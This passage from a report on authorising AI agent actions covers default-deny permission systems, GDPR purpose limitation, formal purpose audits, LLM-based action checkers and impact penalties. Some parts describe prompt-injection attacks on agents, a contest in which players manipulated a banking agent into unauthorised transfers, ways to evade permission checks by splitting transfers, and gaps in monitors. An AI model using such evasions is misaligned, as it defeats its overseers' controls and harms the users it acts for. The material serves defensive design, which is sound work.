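In tests without attacks, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by at most 4.3 points. AIRGuard's losses on DTAP-150 were much larger, but the two teams used different tasks and models, so the designs can't be ranked from these figures. The smaller drop does show that an agent under a default-deny rule can still complete nearly as many legitimate tasks.

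### Who writes the permissions

One objection to default-deny is that somebody has to write all the permissions. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, for which people write them by hand. The passport is a signed document that lists what an agent may do, with limits such as a maximum payment or a set of approved websites. Software refuses any call that the passport doesn't list, that no policy covers, or that breaks a limit. The check doesn't use a model, so the same call always gets the same answer, usually in about 53 milliseconds.

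Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the passport, acknowledges that people must write and update its policies. The passport also belongs to the agent rather than the request. If the passport lists exports for another job and the destination is on the approved list, the export call from the summary example goes through.

Intent certificates and ToolFence avoid most of the manual work by having software draft permissions for each request. The drafts can be inaccurate, as the models' trouble with exact records shows. An error is less dangerous when the draft can only narrow existing rights, because a person has already set the outer limit. That is a good reason to combine a hand-written limit that rarely changes with permissions drafted for each request.

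Permission systems also need psychological acceptability, because users who find permissions tedious to write will write broad ones, as many Claude Code users did with their standing permissions for shell commands.

### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

Even a careful person writing a list of permissions can't foresee every step of an open-ended task. The number of possible tools is also very large. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to answer an email and attach a named file from a cloud drive. The agent may have to search the drive and inspect several files first, and the initial list could easily leave out permission to search.

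Their experiments suggest that this objection is right about fixed lists. On ASB, with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, they removed the judge so that the initial permissions were final and every unlisted step was refused. The share of tasks the agent completed while under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than the 40.1% it completed with no defence. The attack success rate barely changed, falling from 5.1% to 4.8%.

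The judge can add permissions to the list during a task, but an unlisted step still doesn't run until there is a reason to allow it. To save time, ToolFence stores the general form of permissions the judge has approved, which halved the number of decisions the judge had to make. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of remembered approvals. ToolFence addresses part of the risk by storing no recipients or amounts, which the monitor still checks in every call.

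Zhu and Wang instead split the task. Suppose a user says, "Find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve." The first certificate covers only finding and showing the duplicates. After the user picks a record, the gateway issues a second certificate for deleting it. This works well when a task has a natural point for the user to choose, but it is less useful for a job that has to run overnight.

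### When the permission is too broad

Saltzer and Schroeder's argument about mistakes applies to permissions that somebody forgot to grant. A permission that is too broad behaves more like a faulty exclusion rule, because it allows actions it should not and nobody complains.

Uchibeke reports a public contest that shows how much an agent's security depends on the permissions it is granted. Players tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers it shouldn't make. At the easiest level, where the agent's passport allowed any recipient and set high limits, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%). At the hardest level, none of 879 did. The same software checked the agent's calls at both levels, but under the easiest level's broad policy it approved 581 of the 586 calls it received.

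The zero at the hardest level came from a policy that gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so it would have blocked an honest customer's transfer too. The contest shows that strict permissions can stop an attacker who has already persuaded the model, but it gives no evidence about policies that let an agent do useful work.

Li and colleagues tested narrower permissions on 285 unauthorised proposals. A permission that named only the tool let 89% through. Adding checks on the source of each value, the stage of the task and the number of uses reduced this to under 2% without blocking any of the 227 legitimate proposals. The drop was so large partly because the researchers had added proposals that came at the wrong stage or repeated an action the agent had no uses left for, but the test still shows that only listing the allowed tools rules out little.

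All five remaining unauthorised proposals came from one task. In it, the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's, so the payment matched the request exactly. A permission test can't catch this, because the user was entitled to authorise the payment and did so.

An attacker can also persuade the judge to grant too much. In AgentLAB, instructions spread over several records could make a harmful step look necessary to the task, and 29.4% of attacks on Qwen3-max still succeeded. Several acceptable actions can also add up to an unacceptable one. Uchibeke's passport checks each call separately, so an agent could split a large forbidden transfer into many small permitted ones. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such combined effects among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. AIRGuard's history and ToolFence's limit on uses each address part of this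 problem.

### Permitted but pointless actions

Permission to take an action also doesn't make it worth taking, as the second scan in the disk example showed. The more detailed designs prevent some waste as a side effect. ToolFence's limit on uses would stop an agent from paying the same bill twice, but the limit exempts reading, so the second scan would still run. An intent certificate removes tools that have nothing to do with the request, which prevents irrelevant actions better than redundant ones. An agent with a certificate to read this month's records could read them five times, and every call would match the user's request.

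## The case for requiring a purpose: data-protection law

Someone can hold information legitimately and still misuse it. Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, described three such cases in *Privacy Commissioner's Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases* (2026). Domestic helpers had given their employers' names, home addresses and telephone numbers to lenders when applying for loans. The helpers probably needed most of those details for their work, which had nothing to do with the loans. Hong Kong law forbids using personal data for a new, unrelated purpose unless the person concerned expressly agrees, and the regulator sent the helpers warning letters. On the same day, it published guidance on AI agents, which can have similar access to a household's or a company's information.

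A permission test that checked only whether the helpers could know the address would have passed them. Data-protection law adds a purpose test.

### What a controller has to show

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), applies a default-deny rule to processing personal data. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, and processing covers almost anything a computer can do with it, including looking it up. The duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

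Under Article 6, processing is unlawful unless at least one of six grounds (a "lawful basis") applies:

- The person has consented.
- A contract with the person makes the processing necessary.
- The controller has a legal obligation to do it.
- It is necessary to protect someone's vital interests, such as their life.
- It is necessary for a task in the public interest or for the exercise of official authority.
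- It is necessary for a legitimate interest, and the person's own interests and rights do not override that interest.

Consent works as a permission test, but the permission must come from the person the data describe, who may not be the agent's user. The last ground is closer to a benefit test, because it requires weighing one party's interests against another's.

Even with a lawful basis, a controller may collect data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in ways that are incompatible with them. This rule, called purpose limitation, is in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR. Article 5(1)(c), on data minimisation, restricts the data to what those purposes require. For example, a shop that delivers a sofa needs the customer's address but not their date of birth.

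Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for demonstrating compliance. If nobody can explain why an agent opened a customer's file, that counts against the company that runs the agent.

### Using old data for a new purpose

A controller may later want to use data for something else. If the person has consented to the new use, or a law of a suitable kind provides for it, the controller can go ahead. Otherwise, Article 6(4) requires the controller to judge whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, taking into account:

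- any link between the two purposes
- the context in which the controller collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, especially whether they concern health or another sensitive subject
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

The article's list of factors is not exhaustive, and it assigns them no weights. If the shop learned that the sofa was a fire hazard, using the delivery address to warn the customer would almost certainly be compatible with the original purpose, but selling the address to an insurer would not be.

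*Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, stresses that the provision is a compatibility test, not a lawful basis for processing. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a similar point to the version of the GDPR that Britain kept after leaving the EU. In the official UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, a new Article 5(3) states that compatibility alone does not make processing lawful. The Act also requires compatibility to be judged against the purposes for which the current controller collected the data, so a company that buys a customer list would look to its own reason for buying it. The Act keeps the requirement of a specified, explicit and legitimate purpose, as well as the wording on data minimisation.

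The EU has not yet changed its own text. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text can't start until the European Parliament has settled its position, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

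The campaign group noyb, in *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”* (2026), objects to a proposed article under which companies that process personal data "in the context of AI" would generally have an overriding legitimate interest. People could still object in some cases. If noyb has read the article correctly, an AI company relying on this ground would no longer have to justify the processing first, which would shift the burden of proof and bring the rule close to default-permit. White describes the member states' changes more mildly, as clarifying the lawful ground for using data in AI training, along with a need for safeguards.

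### The deer-hunting case

The GDPR treats a private company roughly like an English local council, which, unlike a private person, needs positive legal authority to act. *Fewings*, the deer-hunting case, shows that this authority can depend on why the council acts as well as what it does.

Somerset County Council owned about 148 acres of common land where a hunt chased red deer with hounds. In August 1993 the councillors voted by 26 to 22 to ban the hunting, mainly because the majority thought it cruel. A private landowner could have banned it for that reason or for none, but the council's power came from a 1972 statute that let it acquire land for "the benefit, improvement or development of their area". The parties accepted that the same words governed how it managed the land.

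Mr Justice Laws quashed the ban. According to Tan's *Law Report* (1994), he ruled that the council could not rely on moral considerations and had to judge objectively how the land, including its deer, should be managed. The Court of Appeal upheld the result by two to one in 1995. According to Casemine's *R v. Somerset CC Ex p. Fewings (Quantock Staghounds)*, a summary of that judgment, the majority found that the council had behaved like a private landowner and had not properly applied the statutory test. They left open whether a similar ban could be lawful if the council based it on considerations the statute recognised.

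The council owned the land and had the power to manage it, so it would have passed a simple permission test, but it failed a purpose test. An agent's tool calls can raise the same difficulty, because opening a personnel file to correct an address looks the same in a log as opening it to find out a salary.

Lord Justice Simon Brown, who dissented, read "benefit" broadly enough to include ethical concerns about animals. So judges who agree that a public body needs a purpose can still disagree about what that purpose covers.

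Mortimer shows that the dispute between *Fewings* and *Malone*, the telephone-tapping case, is narrow. Both sides accept that a body created by statute has only the powers its statute gives it, but they disagree about the police and central government departments. New Zealand has an intermediate arrangement, in which some statutory bodies may do anything an adult may do, but only to perform their functions. A user could similarly give an agent wide powers that it may use only for its task.

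### What regulators expect of agents

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on AI agents in January 2026. In the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO says organisations need "a justifiable reason" for giving an agent access to information and for what the agent then does with it. It warns that the chance the information will be useful later is not enough to justify access. Organisations also need a specified purpose at each stage, from developing the system to running it.

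The ICO expects future agents to strain these rules by finding new uses for personal information. An agent might seek out details about someone without their knowledge, or reuse information that an organisation collected for another purpose. The organisation would still be responsible, even if it blamed the agent.

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, published a longer guide in February 2026, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. It starts from the position that using an agent "is not a purpose in itself". If an agent takes over travel bookings from a clerk and consults the same services, the company is processing the same data as before and needs no new legal basis. It does need one for any additional processing the agent's work involves.

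The AEPD illustrates data minimisation with a company that wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download and search the whole list, but it would then process every other guest's data. It could instead ask the organiser about that one employee. A human assistant would face the same choice, so the result depends on how the company designs the task and what instructions it gives.

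Regulators are still working out how to supervise agents. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said it had recently been in contact with several global technology companies about their agents and the training of related models. It is the lead EU regulator for those companies.

### A medical appointment in a calendar

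Suppose a company uses an agent to manage its employees' calendars and has told them the purpose is to arrange meetings and avoid clashes. (The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, so it might not apply to someone running the same agent on a family calendar.) One employee accepts an invitation headed "Chemotherapy, City Hospital, Tuesdays 2–4 pm". The agent reads the invitation and could use it in several ways.

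| Use | Covered by the scheduling purpose? | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the time free | Yes | The times |
| Move a meeting that clashes | Yes | The times |
| Tell colleagues why the meeting moved | No | None, since "unavailable" is enough |
| Leave time to travel back | Probably | The length of the journey |
| Keep Wednesday mornings free in case the employee is tired | Doubtful | A guess about the employee's health |
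| Store the illness in memory for later tasks | No | None for scheduling |
| Warn managers about likely absences | No | The illness and the likely course of treatment |

The agent had to open the invitation to learn the time, so the lookup passes a purpose test. The seven uses differ only in what happens after the lookup, so a check on access alone would treat them all alike.

Keeping Wednesday mornings free might be kind, but it relies on guessing at health information the employee never offered. The ICO wants organisations to assess beforehand whether an agent could draw such inferences, even when the agent's purpose has nothing to do with health. The company could avoid the problem by letting employees state the hours they prefer.

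Warning managers is a new purpose, and under the factors in Article 6(4) it is almost certainly incompatible with scheduling. The two purposes share little beyond an interest in when the employee is at work. The employee entered the appointment to avoid clashes, in a calendar run by an employer with power over their career. The data concern a serious illness, and the employee could lose a project or a promotion. The warning also has to identify the employee, unlike a forecast of absences across a large department, which could leave out names.

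Consent would remove the need for that test. However, the ICO doubts that explicit consent will often work for agents unless people have a genuine choice, and an employee may not feel free to refuse an employer. If the invitation had mentioned a colleague's treatment, the employee's consent would not help, because the information is about the colleague.

The permitted uses also raise a problem, because the company's agent has just read health data, and Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless an additional condition applies. The guest-list example suggests having the calendar tool return only the times when someone is busy. The agent could still do most of its scheduling, and the language model would never receive the heading.

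This would also help with what the AEPD calls the Rule of 2, a minimum security standard that others first developed for web browsers. Under this rule, an agent should not combine uncontrolled input, access to sensitive information and automatic action without human supervision. A calendar agent can easily combine all three, because outsiders can send invitations, calendars contain private details and the agent replies by itself. Hiding the headings removes much of the sensitive information.

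### Purposes broad enough to cover everything

An operator could escape most of these limits by choosing a broader purpose. If the company had said that its agent was for "supporting the workforce", it could have argued that every use in the table qualified. The ICO warns that organisations may set purposes too broadly in order to cover all potential operations. Data minimisation is little help, because it limits data to what the purpose requires, and a broader purpose requires more data.

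The law requires a purpose to be specific and stated openly. A label as general as "advertising" or "IT security" doesn't qualify, so "supporting the workforce" probably wouldn't either. The ICO also says data should be used in ways people would reasonably expect, and few employees would expect a scheduling tool to report on their cancer treatment. Because the operator has to publish the purpose, employees and regulators can challenge one that is too vague.

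This answer works better against some uses than others. No plausible statement of a scheduling purpose covers selling health data to an insurer. It is much harder to say whether one covers keeping Wednesday mornings free, and an operator can include such cases by wording the purpose slightly more broadly. As in *Fewings*, reasonable people will disagree about what the wording covers.

### Agents without a single purpose

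Another objection is that a general-purpose agent has no single purpose to specify. Minssen argues in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (2026) that agents which pursue open-ended objectives and create their own workflows fundamentally challenge laws built on consent and purpose limitation.

The AEPD ties purpose to the processing rather than the tool, and notes that one agent can take part in several kinds of processing. Similarly, a company needs a reason for each mailing list it keeps, even though its email program has no single purpose. For a general-purpose agent, each task can supply the purpose. Zhu and Wang's intent certificates come close to this because the gateway issues each certificate for one request and lets it expire.

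The answer is weaker when the request is open-ended. "Book me a flight to Oslo" limits what the agent needs to look at, but "keep my affairs in order" hardly limits it.

Memory is a further difficulty because it carries information from one task to another. The AEPD gives the example of a customer-service agent that stores past complaints to respond better to new ones. The company has to consider whether the agent needs the earlier customers' personal data for that. If the memory is shared, someone might also extract another customer's details from it. Keeping a separate memory for each purpose reduces both problems, but then the agent can't use what it learned in one job in another.

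### The argument for wider access

Some of the organisations and experts the ICO consulted favoured giving agents broad access to information from the start, with controls. They argued that context helps an agent learn, perform better and personalise its results. Some warned that too little access to data, systems and tools would significantly limit what agents can do. Others preferred detailed user controls, and some suggested that people might grant access to more information gradually, once the system had proved reliable.

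The ICO replied that the law permits organisations to process only the personal information they need for the specified purpose. It said that agents that comply will depend on tools for managing access, which it compared to the principle of least privilege. It admitted that nobody yet knows which technical measures will let an agent achieve its goals while handling data appropriately, and it gave no measurements of how much usefulness an agent loses by complying.

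The two sides may be closer than they seem. An assistant that has to notice when a flight clashes with a school play needs both the user's email and the calendar, and purpose limitation allows that access because the task requires it. The two sides disagree about information whose use nobody can name in advance. Supporters of wide access expect some of it to prove valuable, and they may well be right, but the ICO does not accept that expectation as a reason for access.

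### The operator and the individual tool call

The law applies to an agent only through its operator, and usually after the event. A company can therefore be legally bound by a default-deny rule while its agent runs under default-permit, reading any data its credentials let it access.

That is a fair criticism of how the law works, but the operator's duty still covers individual calls, because each lookup of personal data is processing. The headline of a news report on the Spanish guide, apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* (2026), goes further, attributing to the AEPD the view that every call creates a new data output with legal weight. Even so, some calls need no new legal basis, such as those in the AEPD's travel example that repeat what the clerk used to do.

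An operator has to turn the legal duty into checks that run while the agent works. The AEPD suggests lists of approved services, checks on the parameters of each tool call and human supervision of tools that could have a large impact. The ICO says an agent could ask a person before it opens personal information. The operator also has to establish who is responsible. A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026) notes that this is more complicated when an agent acts autonomously.

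Most of these checks enforce permissions or call in a person. A list of approved services can keep the calendar agent away from the payroll system, but it can't be used to tell whether a particular lookup serves the scheduling purpose. Software can check that only if someone defines what it means for an action to serve a purpose.

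## A formal test of whether an action serves a purpose

*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) proposes a definition of purpose that software can apply. Under this definition, an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan that fulfils the purpose as well as possible and contains no redundant action. The paper is for auditors, who need a test because privacy laws and policies limit the purposes for which people may use data but don't explain how to tell whether an action serves one. Earlier enforcement software relied on someone to label each action's purpose by intuition.

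In the main example, a physician takes an X-ray at a hospital and then sends the patient's record to a private practice for a special analysis. The physician owns the practice. The hospital may share the record only for treatment, and an auditor wants to know whether the referral was for treatment or for profit.

### Plans, rewards and discounting

The definition uses a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions with uncertain outcomes. It has five parts:

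- states, which are the situations the agent can be in, such as having a clear X-ray
- actions
- the probability that an action in one state leads to each of the others
- a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each state
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

In a purpose test, the reward measures only how well an action fulfils the purpose. If the purpose is treatment, a diagnosis might score 12 and a fee 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a diagnosis one step later is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, and a diagnosis two steps later is worth 0.9² × 12 = 9.72.

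A plan picks one action for every state. To compare actions, the auditor calculates what each is worth if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards:

Q\*(*s*, *a*) = r(*s*, *a*) + γ × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × V\*(*s′*)

Here r is the immediate reward, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and V\*(*s′*) is the value of the best plan starting from *s′*. The sum runs over all possible next states. A plan is optimal if it always picks an action with the highest Q\*.

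### The X-ray

In the model, taking the X-ray scores nothing in itself. With probability 0.9 the image is clear, and the physician can make a diagnosis worth 12. Otherwise the physician has to send the record to the practice, where the analysis makes a diagnosis possible with probability 0.8. For illustration, let γ be 0.9. Working backwards from the end gives:

- Sending the record when the X-ray is unclear is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64.
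- Diagnosing at once when the X-ray is clear is worth 12.
- Taking the X-ray is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 8.64), or about 10.5.

Now suppose the X-ray is clear and the physician sends the record before making the diagnosis. The diagnosis is as good but comes a step later, so sending the record first is worth only 10.8, while diagnosing at once is worth 12. Sending the record is therefore not part of an optimal plan, so it was not for treatment.

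The physician could instead make the diagnosis first and send the record afterwards. The referral then comes too late to help and delays nothing, so it is worth 0 and the plan is still worth about 10.5. Ordinary optimisation accepts the plan despite the pointless referral.

### The stop action

To exclude such actions, Tschantz and colleagues added an action called "stop", a permanent version of the null action. It earns no reward and changes nothing, and an agent that chooses it does nothing from then on, so stopping is worth 0 in every state.

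An optimal plan is redundant if another optimal plan does the same things but sometimes stops sooner, and never later. The key lemma turns this comparison of whole plans into a check on single actions. An optimal plan σ, which picks action σ(*s*) in state *s*, is non-redundant exactly when

Q\*(*s*, σ(*s*)) > 0 for every state *s* in which σ(*s*) is not "stop"

The agent can always stop and get 0, so an optimal plan never includes an action worth less than that. If a plan includes an action worth exactly 0, the agent could stop there instead and lose nothing, so the action is redundant. If an action is worth more than 0, stopping would lose value, so no optimal plan stops at that point.

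The disk example from the start of the report shows both parts of the test. If the agent scans a second time before deleting the cache, it frees the space later, so the scan is worse than deleting at once. If the agent scans again when nothing is left to delete, the scan is worth 0, and only the stop rule excludes it.

The lemma resembles a benefit test, since it compares each action with doing nothing. But the reward covers only the purpose, so it leaves out money, risk and harm to anything else unless the modeller adds them. This can make the test too demanding as well as too lenient. If the only purpose is to free space, the best plan is to delete last year's backup along with the cache. An agent that cautiously stopped after deleting the cache would fail, because stopping is worth 0 and deleting the backup is worth more. The modeller would have to reduce the reward for deleting the backup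 or remove that action from the available ones.

### Redundant and unnecessary actions

Tschantz and colleagues rejected the view that an action serves a purpose only if the purpose requires it, because there is often more than one way to reach a goal. Suppose a physician can make a diagnosis either by sending the record to a specialist or by ordering an MRI scan. Neither is necessary, since the other would do. Under a necessity test, whichever the physician chose would not count as being for diagnosis, even though that was the reason for doing it.

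Non-redundancy is a weaker requirement. An action is non-redundant if removing it, while keeping the rest of the plan fixed, would leave the purpose less well served. If a physician has ordered no MRI, removing the referral would leave them without a diagnosis, so the referral is non-redundant. The idea comes from the philosopher John Mackie's work on causation. It also allows for purposes that people fulfil by degrees. For example, a second opinion is redundant unless it improves the diagnosis.

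An action can also serve a purpose even if that purpose is never achieved. In the X-ray model, 2% of patients get no diagnosis even under the best plan, because the X-ray is unclear and the analysis then fails. The physician still sent those patients' records for the purpose of treatment, because the plan had the best expected result when the physician chose it.

### How people understand "purpose"

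Many earlier enforcement methods seemed to assume that an action is for a purpose only if it furthers that purpose. To compare this view with their own, Tschantz and colleagues surveyed paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants read that a hospital shares patients' records with outside specialists only to provide treatment. They judged four cases, in random order, in which a case worker shared a record. The case worker's sole goal was either to treat the patient or to cut the hospital's costs, and the specialist's treatment either succeeded or failed.

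Of the 207 people who completed the survey, the researchers excluded 20 who got two or more of eight simple factual questions wrong. The other 187 answered as follows when asked whether the case worker had obeyed the policy (the rest didn't know):

| Case worker's goal | Treatment | Obeyed | Did not obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Succeeded | 97% | 2% |
| Treat the patient | Failed | 95% | 4% |
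| Cut costs | Succeeded | 24% | 71% |
| Cut costs | Failed | 17% | 79% |

The case worker's goal mattered far more than the result. When the case worker planned treatment but it failed, only 4% saw a violation, though an outcome-based definition implies one. Answers were similar when the question was whether the case worker had shared the record "for the purpose of treatment".

This is good evidence that people connect purpose with planning, but it has limits. Every case stated the case worker's goal, which may have led people to think about plans. The researchers also warned participants that they might withhold payment for arbitrary answers, which could have encouraged people to give the answers they thought were wanted. Because no case involved a redundant action or a second-best plan, the survey supports a general link between purpose and planning more than it supports the formal test's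 strict requirements.

### What a log can prove

An auditor usually has a record of what someone did but not of what they planned. The auditing algorithm first checks whether the logged behaviour could have come from some plan in the model. It then reports a mismatch if any logged action was worth less than the best alternative, or was worth nothing and was not "stop".

If the log shows a clear X-ray, a referral and then a diagnosis, the algorithm reports a mismatch, which means the physician broke the rule, assuming the model is right. If the X-ray was unclear, the referral fits the best plan for treatment and the algorithm reports no mismatch.

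But a physician interested only in money might have done the same. Tschantz and colleagues described a second version of the model in which the purpose is profit, and a referral after the X-ray earns 9. Taking the X-ray and sending the record when the image is unclear fit both treatment and profit, so no one can tell from the log which purpose the physician had in mind, and a greedy physician who referred only the unclear cases would never be caught.

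Under a rule that allows data use only for treatment, a mismatch therefore proves a violation, but a match doesn't prove compliance. If a rule instead forbids using data for profit, a mismatch proves that the physician complied, because nobody pursuing profit would have taken the logged actions. A match doesn't prove a violation, since the physician may have taken the same actions for another purpose.

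Tschantz and colleagues considered this a modest loss, since someone whose log matches is doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons. Most of their respondents were stricter. When the case worker shared the record to save money and the patient recovered, 71% still saw a violation, yet an audit would find none if sharing was also the best plan for treatment. Some respondents agreed with the algorithm's result, arguing that the sharing was for treatment because someone planning treatment would have done the same.

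People also tend to pursue several purposes at once. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011), an earlier version of the work, notes that one plan may then contain actions for different purposes, and that it can be hard to tell which action serves which purpose.

An auditor who applies the test to a log follows something like default-permit, accepting any behaviour that the calculation cannot rule out. Software could instead apply default-deny by running the calculation before each action and refusing any action that falls outside the best plans.

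### Building and solving the model

The auditor has to know what the physician could have done, how likely each outcome was and how much each one would have helped the patient. For a hospital procedure, records of past cases may supply some of these numbers. They are much harder to get for an agent that writes a new script for every job.

Larger models also quickly become slow to solve. Tschantz and colleagues modelled a physician with access to a regional database of medical records. The physician can either read the record of someone who may never become a patient or spend the time studying. If the model tracks the physician's last *h* actions and covers *h* patients, it has (*h* + 2)^(*h* + 1) states, which is 64 for *h* = 2, 625 for *h* = 3 and 7,776 for *h* = 4. On a laptop of the time, with code not optimised for speed, a single audit took between 1 and 27 seconds for *h* = 2, and between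 4 and 70 minutes for *h* = 3. Current computers are much faster, but the number of states still grows just as steeply with *h*.

The calculation can still be useful if someone does it once and turns the result into a simple rule. When the chance that a given person would be the next patient was 1 in 100, reading that person's record was justified only if it improved care about 97 times as much as studying did. At 1 in 10,000, it had to improve care about 9,700 times as much. A large hospital could reasonably conclude that physicians should read a stranger's record only if they have reason to expect that person as a patient.

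To save time, the researchers' program estimates each action's value within a margin of error and reports an action as redundant only when the upper estimate is 0 or less. If an action is worth exactly 0, the upper estimate always stays slightly above 0, so the program never detects an action whose only fault is redundancy, such as the referral after the diagnosis. An exact solver would detect it but is often impractical for large models.

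The test also requires people to plan perfectly, which the researchers acknowledged is unrealistic. A physician who chose the second-best scan in good faith would fail it, and so would an AI agent that tried a reasonable command before finding a better one.

### Looking up information and using it

A test of visible actions can't settle the calendar example in the previous section, because the same lookup can lead to acceptable or unacceptable uses. In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013), Tschantz, Datta and Wing extended their definition to cover this problem and applied it to any agent that plans, whether a person, an organisation or an AI system.

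One example is an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing, although its database returns gender with everything else. One advertisement scores 9 with women and 3 with men, another does the reverse, and a third scores 7 with everyone. A network that knows a visitor's gender does best by showing the advertisement that scores 9 with that gender. If it has to ignore gender, and men and women visit equally often, each targeted advertisement averages 6, so it should show everyone the third. An auditor calculates the best plan for an agent that can't tell men from women, then compares the network's behaviour with that plan.

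Tschantz and colleagues distinguished an agent that plans without the forbidden information from one that only behaves as if it did. An auditor can check only the behaviour, so an agent could use the forbidden information and still pass the test. Suppose the third advertisement comes in two equally good versions. The network could show one to women and the other to men, which would reveal each visitor's gender to an outsider who saw the advertisement. Every choice would pass the test, because both versions score 7. An auditor could detect the pattern only by comparing many visitors.

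### Later tests for software agents

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, applied a related test to self-driving cars. After a collision, they ask how close the car's driving was to the driving most likely to cause it. The score is

ρ = (P_car − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

where P_car is the probability of a collision given how the car drives, and P_min and P_max are the lowest and highest probabilities that any realistic way of driving would have produced. If those limits were 10% and 60%, and the car's driving led to a 50% chance, the score would be 0.8. A high score is evidence of intent only if the car had real influence over the result, which the gap between the limits measures. When the evidence is unclear, the method examines similar situations, such as one in which the pedestrian was visible earlier.

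Using thresholds instead of requiring a perfect plan allows for faulty sensors and limited computing power. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that generalises the score, cautions that a high value at a single moment may have other explanations. Both works look for evidence of a harmful aim after the agent has acted, so they are closer to a harm screen than to a demand for positive justification.

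Language-model agents rarely work in settings where anyone can list all the possible states. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for a secure agent. One is "action alignment", which requires each action to serve the user's objective. They define it with an idealised function that scores how well an action fits the objective, and they acknowledge that a perfect version of this function may not exist.

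Practical checks instead use a language model to judge whether an action serves a purpose. *The Task Shield* (2024) checks whether a tool call contributes to the user's task, either directly or as a reasonable intermediate step. InferAct, the system in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (2024), infers an agent's apparent task from its behaviour and compares it with the user's request.

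A purpose test can be default-permit or default-deny, depending on what the model does when it is unsure. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes a check on whether a tool's description fits the task. The model is instructed to answer yes by default, and no only if the tool is "completely unrelated to the task". This default-permit test would probably allow a disk agent to use any tool that deals with files.

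*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition for agents that operate a computer through its screen. An action must serve the user's instruction, cause no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and be reasonably interpretable as contributing to the task. It doesn't have to be the best action or even succeed. This avoids the unrealistic standard of the 2012 test but loses its protection against redundant actions, so a second scan of the disk could pass as an inefficient but honest attempt.

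To measure how well models apply this definition, Ning and colleagues had people label 2,264 actions, 1,000 of which failed it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking as the judge, their checker, DeAction, missed 23% of the failing actions, and its published precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the acceptable ones. Adapted versions of Task Shield and InferAct missed 26% and 30%, and wrongly flagged about 37% and 44%. All three systems used the same model, so much of the difference comes from how each one asked the question and what it showed the model. DeAction summarises what the agent has done so far, predicts what the action will do and then judges whether it fits the task.

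Even a 7% rate could cause many false alarms in ordinary use, where unacceptable actions are much rarer than in the test set. If only one action in 100 were unacceptable, about nine in ten of DeAction's flags would be wrong. DeAction reduces the harm from false alarms by giving the agent the reason for each flag and letting it try again. On tasks without attacks, adding DeAction changed the success rates of three agents from 42.9% to 40.7%, from 26.0% to 30.7% and from 39.0% to 39.6%. Across these tasks and a set with planted attacks, the check averaged 7.2 seconds per step, about a quarter of the total time.

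## The case for charging an agent for the changes it makes

A purpose test counts only progress towards the purpose, which is why the best plan for freeing disk space included deleting last year's backup. An impact penalty addresses this by subtracting from the agent's reward when it changes its surroundings. The agent can still make a change if the task reward outweighs the penalty.

In its simplest form, the score of an action *a* is

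score(*a*) = R(*a*) − λ × I(*a*)

where R is the task reward, I is the impact and λ is a weight that the designer chooses. The null action earns nothing and changes nothing, so it scores 0, and an agent gains by acting only if R(*a*) is greater than λ × I(*a*). This is a graded demand for positive justification, because a bigger change needs a bigger reward. It resembles the benefit test, except that nobody has to know whether a change is harmful before the agent pays for it.

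Impact penalties combine default-permit and default-deny. An action that changes nothing needs no justification, but any other action needs some. Designers usually build the penalty into the reward the agent learns to maximise or the score it uses to compare plans, so no outside software has to block the agent's actions.

### A vase in the way

Suppose a robot has to cross a room. The shortest route breaks a vase, earns a reward of 1.0 and has an impact of 0.8. A detour takes longer and earns 0.9, but its impact is only 0.1.

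| Weight | Break the vase | Take the detour | Do nothing | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | Break the vase |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | Take the detour |
| 9 | −6.2 | 0 | 0 | Tie between the detour and nothing |
| 10 | −7.0 | −0.1 | 0 | Do nothing |

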